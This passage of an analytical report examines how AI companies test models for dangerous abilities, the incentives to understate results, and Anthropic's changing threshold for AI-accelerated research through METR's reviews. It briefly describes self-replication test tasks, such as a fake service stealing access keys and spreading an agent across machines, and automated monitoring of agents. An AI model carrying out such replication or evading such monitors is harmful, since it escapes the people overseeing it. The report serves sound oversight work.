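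Uneven scrutiny has a similar effect. Suppose a team repeats a test whenever the result is alarming and accepts the second result, but never repeats a reassuring one. A test that misses 30% of dangerous models would then miss 51%, because the repeat misses 30% of those that the first run caught. The team may have a good reason for every repeat, since alarming results are sometimes wrong, but so are reassuring ones. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises Anthropic for following up only with staff whose survey answers implied higher risk, although METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard.

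Testers can also stop too early. A low score is reassuring only if they have made a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, collected examples of weak effort in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025):

- On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 out of the older model.
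- Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.
- Meta tested its models' hacking skills without letting them reason step by step or use tools. When other researchers allowed both, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic check. The examples show that a company's score can be far too low, but not how often this happens or why. Anthropic attributed its gap to differences in infrastructure. Reed and colleagues note that companies sometimes test under severe time pressure, which would lower scores even if nobody wanted them low. Meta's model was not dangerous, but its low scores were not evidence of that.

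Evaluators disagree about how many attempts a model should get at each task. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve such a model easily. It later gave the model one try. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries would pass 65% of the time under the old rule and 10% under the new one. In *New website analyzing AI companies’ model evals*, Stein-Perlman prefers the old rule but mentions that an Anthropic employee he considers reasonable disagrees. Allowing several attempts is fair when the user can easily recognise success, as with working code, but less fair for a laboratory protocol that a novice cannot judge.

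Finally, a developer can decide what counts as an alarming score after seeing the score. Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for evidence that would rule this out. None of the reports set out concrete results that would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. Anthropic published a threshold for many individual tests but did not explain how it combined the results into a decision.

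This doesn't prove that anyone set a pass mark afterwards, but readers could not check. Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench shows why being able to check matters. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said its version of the test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. The company included the test again in its Claude 4 report without mentioning that assessment.

### Karnofsky's account of pressure inside Anthropic

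The best evidence that a company's staff feel these incentives comes from Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have meant slowing down or pausing alone, which he thought could be extremely damaging to the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

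His account of the pressure is credible because it is awkward for his employer, although it also supports his case for dropping the promise to pause. His reassurance about the results is weaker evidence, because people under pressure are poor judges of whether they gave in to it, and he does not go through the individual decisions.

Karnofsky offers a broader argument that companies' judgement is not biased. As models improved on the tests, companies acknowledged greater risk and invested more in safeguards, when they could have built new tests instead. The precautions for Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent support him. But those precautions were manageable for both companies, and Anthropic ruled out ASL-4, which would have been far more burdensome, on fairly thin evidence. That decision is consistent with bias, but also with Opus 4 really falling between the ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds.

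He expects honesty to be easier in the new risk reports because their consequences are less severe. Milder consequences probably reduce the pressure, but they also mean that an alarming conclusion does less to protect anyone.

### Stein-Perlman's review of the companies' reports

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman reviewed the latest reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies published strong scores and then concluded that their models were safe, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

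| Company and risk | Company's conclusion | Published evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | o3 was close to giving novices meaningful help, but not there yet | One test nearly saturated; o3 matched or beat experts on three others | Why expert-level scores did not indicate danger |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably get users through the key stages | Six multiple-choice tests | Human scores, details of the open-ended testing |
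| Anthropic, biology | Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 | Many scores, some with thresholds | What the thresholds meant and which tests were decisive |
| OpenAI, hacking | Models did not do well enough on professional-level challenges | Its Deep Research model solved 70% of them | What score would indicate danger |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | No dangerous ability | Fairly low scores | Its thresholds |
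| Anthropic, hacking | Dangerous ability ruled out for Opus 4 | "Generally higher" performance than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks | The actual results on those networks |

In earlier notes, he wrote that Meta had listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation in a later round of hacking tests but kept the same method. He also wrote that xAI, which makes Grok, had not yet run any dangerous-capability evaluations.

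Reed and colleagues found similar gaps when they checked the three leading companies' biology and chemistry tests against a reporting standard. The best-reported test in the o3 document at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 document and 5 of 19 in Google's. They also added the human scores missing from Google's results. The comparison showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of these.

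One reader who replied to Stein-Perlman defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that a model could score well and still be of little practical use because the tests did not require long-term memory or continuous learning. But this reader did not understand why Anthropic then treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe. Another said they had used Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws, and that anyone who couldn't do so lacked skill. A third asked who gets to decide what counts as a good test.

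The gaps may also have innocent explanations. Ho and Berg suggest that companies may keep their methods vague to avoid spreading hazardous information, and Reed and colleagues add that some details may be commercially valuable. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold questions about weapons, but a poor one for omitting expert scores that other researchers had already published or for not explaining how a company reached its decision.

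### What later reports improved

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all come to accept that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities (Stein-Perlman, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, 2025). This change counts against the idea that companies will always find a way to clear a model. The models were improving, but filters had also made it possible for companies to acknowledge the danger and still release the product.

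Some of the weak explanations were now about the safeguards instead of the models. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their filters were robust. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its own filters, and xAI claimed a level of security against theft that he found very implausible.

Testing methods have since improved. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which examined evidence up to early June 2026, the leading companies now test versions of their models without the usual refusals. Meta gave Muse Spark command-line and programming tools in its hacking tests, and concluded that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to chemical or biological threats. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 was below the Critical threshold in biology partly because it fell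 short of scores set in advance on tests of laboratory and design work. The model exceeded the comparison scores on some knowledge tests, but OpenAI had reason to give these less weight because they were less direct measures of the ability in question.

Outsiders have also had better access. SecureBio (2026) tested early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April with the biology filters off and found that the model beat all the expert scores on its written tests.

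The Future of Life Institute found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, that almost none had an independent review of its evaluations, and that none had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the institute examined. It found no biological test results for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. A company that publishes no tests avoids most of the criticisms that Stein-Perlman made of OpenAI and Anthropic, so outsiders who want better testing should not criticise only the companies that publish.

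### Reasons to find a model dangerous

Some incentives favour caution. Karnofsky thinks much of the old policy's force came from the embarrassment of missing a public goal. Liability is another incentive. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. But these cases are very different from one involving bioweapons, and no company can pay more in damages than it is worth. A written finding that a model is dangerous might also help someone who later sued.

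In the rule, such incentives raise the share of the harm that the developer bears. At a 10% chance of danger, the developer would never act early unless it bore more than a quarter of the harm, and it would act early for a year-long test only if it bore more than half (53%). Employees' moral concern could have the same effect if they have enough influence over the decision.

A dangerous-sounding model can also be good publicity. Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model to about 40 companies after warning that the model could exploit critical infrastructure. Entrepreneur reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the company of using safety warnings as marketing. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus calls the routine "scare, hype, release" and traces it to OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, which was co-written by several people now at Anthropic.

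Gaining attention is a plausible motive for publicising an ability that customers want, such as finding software flaws. It explains less well why a company would give up sales by restricting the model, or block nearly all biology questions. A company that gains attention by calling a model dangerous can also still have an incentive to postpone safeguards, and so to conclude that the model is below the threshold that would require a pause.

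### What happened when factories chose their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to submit a yearly environmental audit, but they chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. An audit often cost less than proper measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

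The researchers assigned auditors at random to half the factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories also reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors. Because the researchers made these changes together, they could not tell how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors.

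AI companies have a more direct conflict of interest because they run most of the tests themselves, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay the outside testers they bring in. But the companies publish far more about their methods than a Gujarat auditor did, and outsiders can test a model after its release. Pollution is also much easier to check than a model's dangers, because an engineer can take a second reading at the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit.

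Duflo and colleagues needed that second reading to show that the reports were biased, because the payment system alone showed only that auditors had a motive. The nearest equivalents in AI are METR's higher RE-Bench score for Sonnet 3.6 and the retest of Meta's models. Both suggest that companies underestimated their models, but these cases aren't a random sample, so they can't provide an error rate comparable to Gujarat's 29%.

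## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, 2024 to 2026

Twice in 2026, METR did something close to a second check of whether AI had sped up Anthropic's own research enough to cross a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has the threshold because a company whose models help build their successors could go from a harmless model to a dangerous one faster than anyone can test for the change.

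Over two years, Anthropic's automated tests for AI-accelerated research saturated, a staff survey replaced them, and the company reworded the threshold several times. In November 2026, it declared that it had met the threshold.

### The wordings

The table is based on the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on the company's online log of revisions. The quotations for 2024 and 2025 come from Anthropic's summaries of each change.

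| Date and version | Wording | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, 2.0 | "AI systems that can significantly advance AI development" | Upgrade safeguards, and until then show that each model is sufficiently far below the threshold |
| March 2025, 2.1, lower level | "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work" | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic has mitigated the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals |
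| March 2025, 2.1, higher level | "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| February 2026, 3.0 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Carry out the company's own plan of security research, logging, alignment assessments and reviewed reports |
| April 2026, 3.1 | "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities" | The same plan |
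| July 2026, 3.4 | "observe or expect double the rate of progress", with further conditions | The same plan |

"Effective scaling" means growth in computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The current policy gives an example of doubling its rate. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective scale grows ninefold. A company progressing at double that rate would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments.

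Under the current policy, Anthropic would also meet the threshold if it had models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when the lower of the two 2025 levels still applied. Most of the company's automated tests of this ability were saturated, so it relied mainly on the opinions of people who had used the model. It had done something similar on a smaller scale with Claude Sonnet 4.5, when none of seven researchers thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's work.

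This time sixteen employees filled in a survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five chose a different answer.

Anthropic messaged those five participants directly to clarify what they meant. It concluded that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

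On 10 February Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". For that reason it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Publishing the report was a sensible precaution, since it supplied much of the written case that Anthropic would have needed if the model had crossed the threshold.

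Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the entry-level threshold, along with Anthropic's implied promise to stop if it lacked the right safeguards.

### METR's first review

METR began reviewing the relevant part of Anthropic's February risk report in early March and published its conclusions in May. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to show this.

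The survey's most damaging weakness was that its lowest answer covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. If all sixteen employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague within three months, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

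The survey's wording also favoured reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the level that the answers might trigger, and its opening line explained that the results would help decide whether to rule that level out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor. It was more worried that some employees had spent little time with the model, and that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as it had found in its own randomised trials with programmers.

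METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research, no model would have fully automated research, but progress could still become much faster. The survey could not detect such a speed-up, even though the higher level of the old threshold had covered that danger.

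METR based its conclusion partly on information Anthropic had given it privately, such as examples of the model's mistakes, and partly on outside evidence. Its tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Safe public use can't support a decision to release a model, because it comes after the release. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6 in February, but it had less reason to be confident than METR had in May.

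The review led to a correction. METR criticised the miscounted answer in the original version of its review, then removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to fix the text. METR advised readers to use the original. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version but allowed both without redactions.

### Mythos Preview and the trend line

For Claude Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026, Anthropic put more weight on a different kind of evidence, its models' scores on a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The index uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability at the same time. Researchers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, so scores can keep rising after any one test saturates, and a steeper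 rise over time means faster progress.

Mythos Preview scored well above the trend. According to system card passages in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and confidently attributed the gains to human research. It called this its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details would have helped competitors.

The method has a built-in delay because a model's score reflects research done before the model existed. The effect of using Mythos Preview as a research assistant could therefore only appear in later models' scores.

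Commentators also disagreed about what the jump meant. Ramez Naam compared Mythos with models from every company and found no acceleration, because Claude models had previously scored below OpenAI's and Mythos had caught up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz considered it meaningful but thought comparing Claude with earlier Claude models was the better way to judge the trend. The threshold does not specify whether "AI progress" means progress at Anthropic or across the industry, but in practice Anthropic has measured its own progress.

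### From productive staff to faster progress

Staff reported much larger gains than the trend line showed. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers reported a median twofold increase in productivity from Opus 4.6 and an average fourfold increase from Mythos Preview. Todd doubts the size of these gains because the survey was informal and favoured the heaviest users. Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos was about 1.6 times.

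Anthropic argued that even a fourfold productivity gain was far too small to double overall progress. It estimated that doubling would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replies that if people really worked forty times as fast, progress would far more than double.

A simple model shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose the pace of progress rises with some fixed power of productivity:

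pace = productivity^a

If doubling the pace of progress takes a fortyfold gain in productivity, then a is about 0.19. If a is 0.5, progress rises with the square root of productivity, so a fourfold gain is enough.

| True gain in productivity | Pace if a = 0.19 | Pace if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 1.6 times | 3.5 times |

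The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. But someone who believed both the employees' figure and the second column would have thought Anthropic was at its threshold by the spring, and someone who accepted Greenblatt's lower figure would have thought it was well short. Nobody can tell which view is right from a productivity survey alone, because the answer also depends on a, which nobody has measured well.

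### The July rewording and the August risk report

Anthropic changed the threshold again in July, and its August risk report discusses the change. Under the new wording, progress counts as doubled only if it is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than causes such as more staff or computing power. And the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

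Anthropic considered a case in which AI makes research twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but progress stays steady or slows because of some other drag, such as ideas becoming harder to find. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wanted to identify the start of a process in which each model speeds up the development of the next. It acknowledged that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

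The August report covered models up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company believed progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had started the acceleration in 2025, but thought AI had been a key factor in keeping it going.

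In September Anthropic published another measure, which divides its AI research into kinds of work and rates how much of each the models do. Claude led 26% of the measured work by August, up from under 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a brief instruction, with a person overseeing it. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area. The measure suggests that the second route to the threshold, replacing the whole research staff, was still some way off, but it doesn't show how much faster the research was going.

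### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published two documents based on a much longer investigation. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

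Those two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR had seen the unredacted report and calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. It thought the public version understated this speedup. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

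In the second document, METR plotted Anthropic's scores on its private index and found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace had about doubled, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. These estimates apply to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to score and may be where models are improving fastest.

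Outsiders could not have found this on their own. Three of the models were unreleased ones that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with only the public models it was still possible to see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

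METR was confident that a faster build-up of computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's best guess of AI's share as about 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold does not require AI to account for the whole doubling, so the figure to compare with it is still 1.9.

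Employees using the strongest internal model now reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR found such reports hard to interpret. If the reports were accurate, they would fit Anthropic's view that very large productivity gains produce modest gains in progress. If employees were exaggerating, as programmers in METR's trials had, smaller productivity gains were producing the same acceleration of progress, and further model improvements could matter more than Anthropic expected.

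METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress within the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, so it was not confident about this.

### What Anthropic redacted

For this study, Anthropic provided METR with scores for unreleased models, data on training, forecasts for a future model and about fifteen interviews with important staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

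METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered much of the analysis of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. In a few cases, Anthropic had withheld relevant information from METR itself.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

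That is a good reason to hide research methods, but a weaker one to hide everything that would let readers judge how close Anthropic was to its threshold. METR did warn that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret. The public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's, as it did in February.

METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the results. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that, based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

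### The share prospectus

Anthropic disclosed the crossing in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in the prospectus.

In the version of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had already occurred, and wrote in the amended filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

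One day before this last version, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that the card and the prospectus can both be true, since the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns where Anthropic's research is heading.

The card's figures made the first statement hard to defend with confidence. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the fits gave a factor of two or more. Since the spring, the company had also come to think that a lasting change of slope fitted the scores better than a single jump.

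Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling and should have treated Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold. He is right that Anthropic could not rule it out, but the test under the current policy is whether Anthropic has determined that it has met the threshold, and an estimate of 1.88 is a reasonable basis for deciding that it has not. He also finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to keep the estimate below two, because METR tested an earlier version that was better at AI research than the released one. That difference could have other causes, and he offers no direct evidence that Anthropic had this motive.

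Based on its tests of that earlier version, METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research. Newer tests were also becoming saturated. Anthropic told METR that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. The model also nearly saturated a long task on which earlier models had scored between half and three-quarters.

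Relying on expected models makes sense when measurements lag behind the research. A company that waited for its benchmark trend to pass two would discover the crossing only after the faster research had already produced new models. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen. The prospectus does not specify the models, how much faster Anthropic expects progress to become, or when. Five days earlier, Anthropic had kept forecasts, among other material, out of METR's public report.

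Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can be held liable for omitting important facts from a prospectus, so the share sale may have prompted a disclosure that the safety policy alone had not.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. As of 5 December, Anthropic does not appear to have done so.

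### What the crossing requires

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to the plan it wrote for that case. Besides the security research and alignment assessments, the plan requires AI systems to check the development logs for threats from people or models, and at least one independent expert to review the company's report on the work.

Much of that work was already under way. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and in October it met its Roadmap goal on finding ways round its own filters. By August, roughly 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. The determination therefore makes the existing work more urgent, but it does not obviously require any safeguard that Anthropic was previously free to omit.

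The review is the clearest new duty. Anthropic published its last risk report on 14 August 2026 and must publish the next within six months, by mid-February 2027. The policy's general rule also requires outside review if that report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions.

It is less clear when a model counts as "highly capable". The policy defines a model as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, but the November determination is based on expected models and does not identify any. Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold but does not yet have a highly capable model, which would postpone the duties tied to that term. The planned review for this threshold does not depend on the term, so using that argument to avoid a review would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy.

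Crossing the threshold does not in itself require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic promised to delay in two situations, and neither is likely to arise while competitors are close behind and disclose so little about their internal models. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, but the determination that the threshold had been crossed did not require it to.

The consequences would have been much more severe in 2025, because the higher level then required safeguards that Anthropic now says it cannot guarantee alone.

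### Whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross

The rewordings made the threshold harder to cross, and three of the changes had a clear effect.

Anthropic's most important change was removing the entry-level threshold in February 2026. A model that could replace junior researchers would have triggered the old policy, but under version 3.0 models had to do the work of whole teams or double the pace of progress. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached the lower threshold. It kept publishing analyses of misaligned models, the main protection attached to that threshold, but it no longer had to produce one when a model reached a particular ability.

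In April Anthropic ruled out the interpretation that doubling researchers' productivity would be enough to cross the threshold. Its staff were already reporting a doubling with Opus 4.6, so if their answers are taken at face value, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold in February under that interpretation. Anthropic had a good reason to reject it, because higher staff productivity does not guarantee faster progress. Anthropic said online that the update did not significantly change the substance, but in its changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to how it applies the threshold.

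The July comparison with the fastest earlier progress also raised the requirement. The fastest sustained period is always at least as fast as the average, so doubling it is at least as hard. If people working without much help from AI had kept up a pace 1.3 times the earlier average for three generations of models, Anthropic would need to reach 2.6 times that average. Anthropic thinks causes other than AI started the acceleration in 2025. If that acceleration counts as part of the baseline, METR's factor of 1.9 overstates how close the company was to the threshold.

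Anthropic also changed when the threshold applies, which may have been as important as the change to its wording. Before 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required stricter safeguards unless a model was sufficiently far below the thresholds. An estimate of 1.88, with nearly a third of the fits at two or above, would not be far enough below. The current policy's requirements apply only once Anthropic determines that the threshold has been crossed.

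By contrast, the words "or expect" let Anthropic declare a crossing before any model had met the threshold, and it did so four months after the July revision. It would have been odd for the company to keep those words and then rely on them if it had reworded the threshold purely to avoid ever reaching it. This case supports Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would be easier once an alarming finding had milder consequences. But it tests Anthropic's honesty less than the old policy would have, because by November declaring the crossing no longer required the company to stop.

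## Accusations that companies moved or reinterpreted their thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research became harder to cross as its models got closer to it. Critics have accused Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI of moving or reinterpreting other thresholds too, and some of these charges are much stronger than others. A revision is not suspicious in itself, since the companies wrote their first policies about models that did not yet exist. Five questions help to tell a reasonable revision from a convenient one:

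- Did the company make the change before or after it knew the test results?
- Did the change loosen the rule or tighten it?
- Did the company announce it?
- Did the company give new evidence for it?
- Which safeguard did the company avoid or delay as a result?

In judging these accusations, the timing of the change and the safeguard it affects usually matter most. A company that loosens a rule before testing can't be sure which models will benefit, but one that loosens it after a bad result knows which safeguard it no longer has to provide. Good evidence can still justify a late change, for example if a laboratory trial shows that an alarming quiz score meant little.

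### Anthropic's replication tasks

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. It defined those signs as a 50% success rate on a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. The sample tasks included building a fake copy of Anthropic's own service that stole users' access keys, and writing a program that spread an AI agent across badly protected machines.

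In a May 2024 test report, Anthropic described the 50% mark as a "yellow line", or warning. A critic argued that reaching the mark should have triggered ASL-3 safeguards, and accused the company of downgrading it without formally amending the policy. No model had reached the mark, so Anthropic had not avoided any safeguards. That October the critic withdrew the accusation, having concluded that the policy was ambiguous but did not really commit Anthropic to treating the mark as a trigger.

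The 2023 policy supports the correction. Its definition of ASL-3 uses the 50% figure, but elsewhere Anthropic called these tests "warning signs" and said it had set the mark low on purpose. Since one success in ten tries was enough to pass a task, a model that succeeded on just under 7% of tries would pass about half the tasks if all were equally hard (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5).

Anthropic also wanted the tests to trigger well before a model became dangerous. It measured the margin in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It planned to test after every fourfold increase and to leave a sixfold margin between the trigger and the level at which a model would become dangerous. A model that just missed the trigger would therefore have at most four times as much effective compute at its next test, which would still be below the dangerous level.

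However, if a model reached the warning line before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could build new tests if it found the old ones too cautious and confirmed that the model was not close to dangerous. But it had to update the published policy, with the board's approval, before resuming training.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It had to define the ASL-4 capabilities and develop tests that would give warning of them before it trained a model beyond the point where the ASL-3 tests triggered.

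*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* appeared in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It reported that the company might have abandoned a 2023 promise to define each safety level in advance, because its latest policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Under an October 2024 revision, the spokesperson said, the levels stood for increasingly strict safeguards and Anthropic no longer had to define each one in advance. After publication, the company added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4.

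Anthropic was right about the thresholds, since it had one for biological weapons and one for AI research and had tested Opus 4 against both. But this answers only part of the charge, because the promise to define ASL-4 arguably covered safeguards as well. Anthropic had explained in a footnote to the 2023 policy that an ASL was primarily a set of safety measures. Other passages mention only capabilities and warning tests, so the wording supports either reading.

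The updated article makes the narrower complaint that the 2025 policy did not include the detailed warning tests. Anthropic clearly had some tests, because it ran them on Opus 4. In 2023 it promised to develop the tests by the deadline, but it did not clearly promise to publish them. Outsiders can't tell whether it had them ready in time.

Anthropic made the change seven months before it released Opus 4, so it probably wasn't trying to get a particular model past a bad result. But the change did loosen the rule, and Anthropic announced it poorly, discussing it in a marked-up copy of the policy without explicitly mentioning it in the main list of revisions.

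Anthropic postponed writing down the safeguards for the next level, which it later said might be impossible without collective action. It might have discovered that problem sooner if it had written the standard. The delay did not leave Opus 4 without any safeguards.

### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

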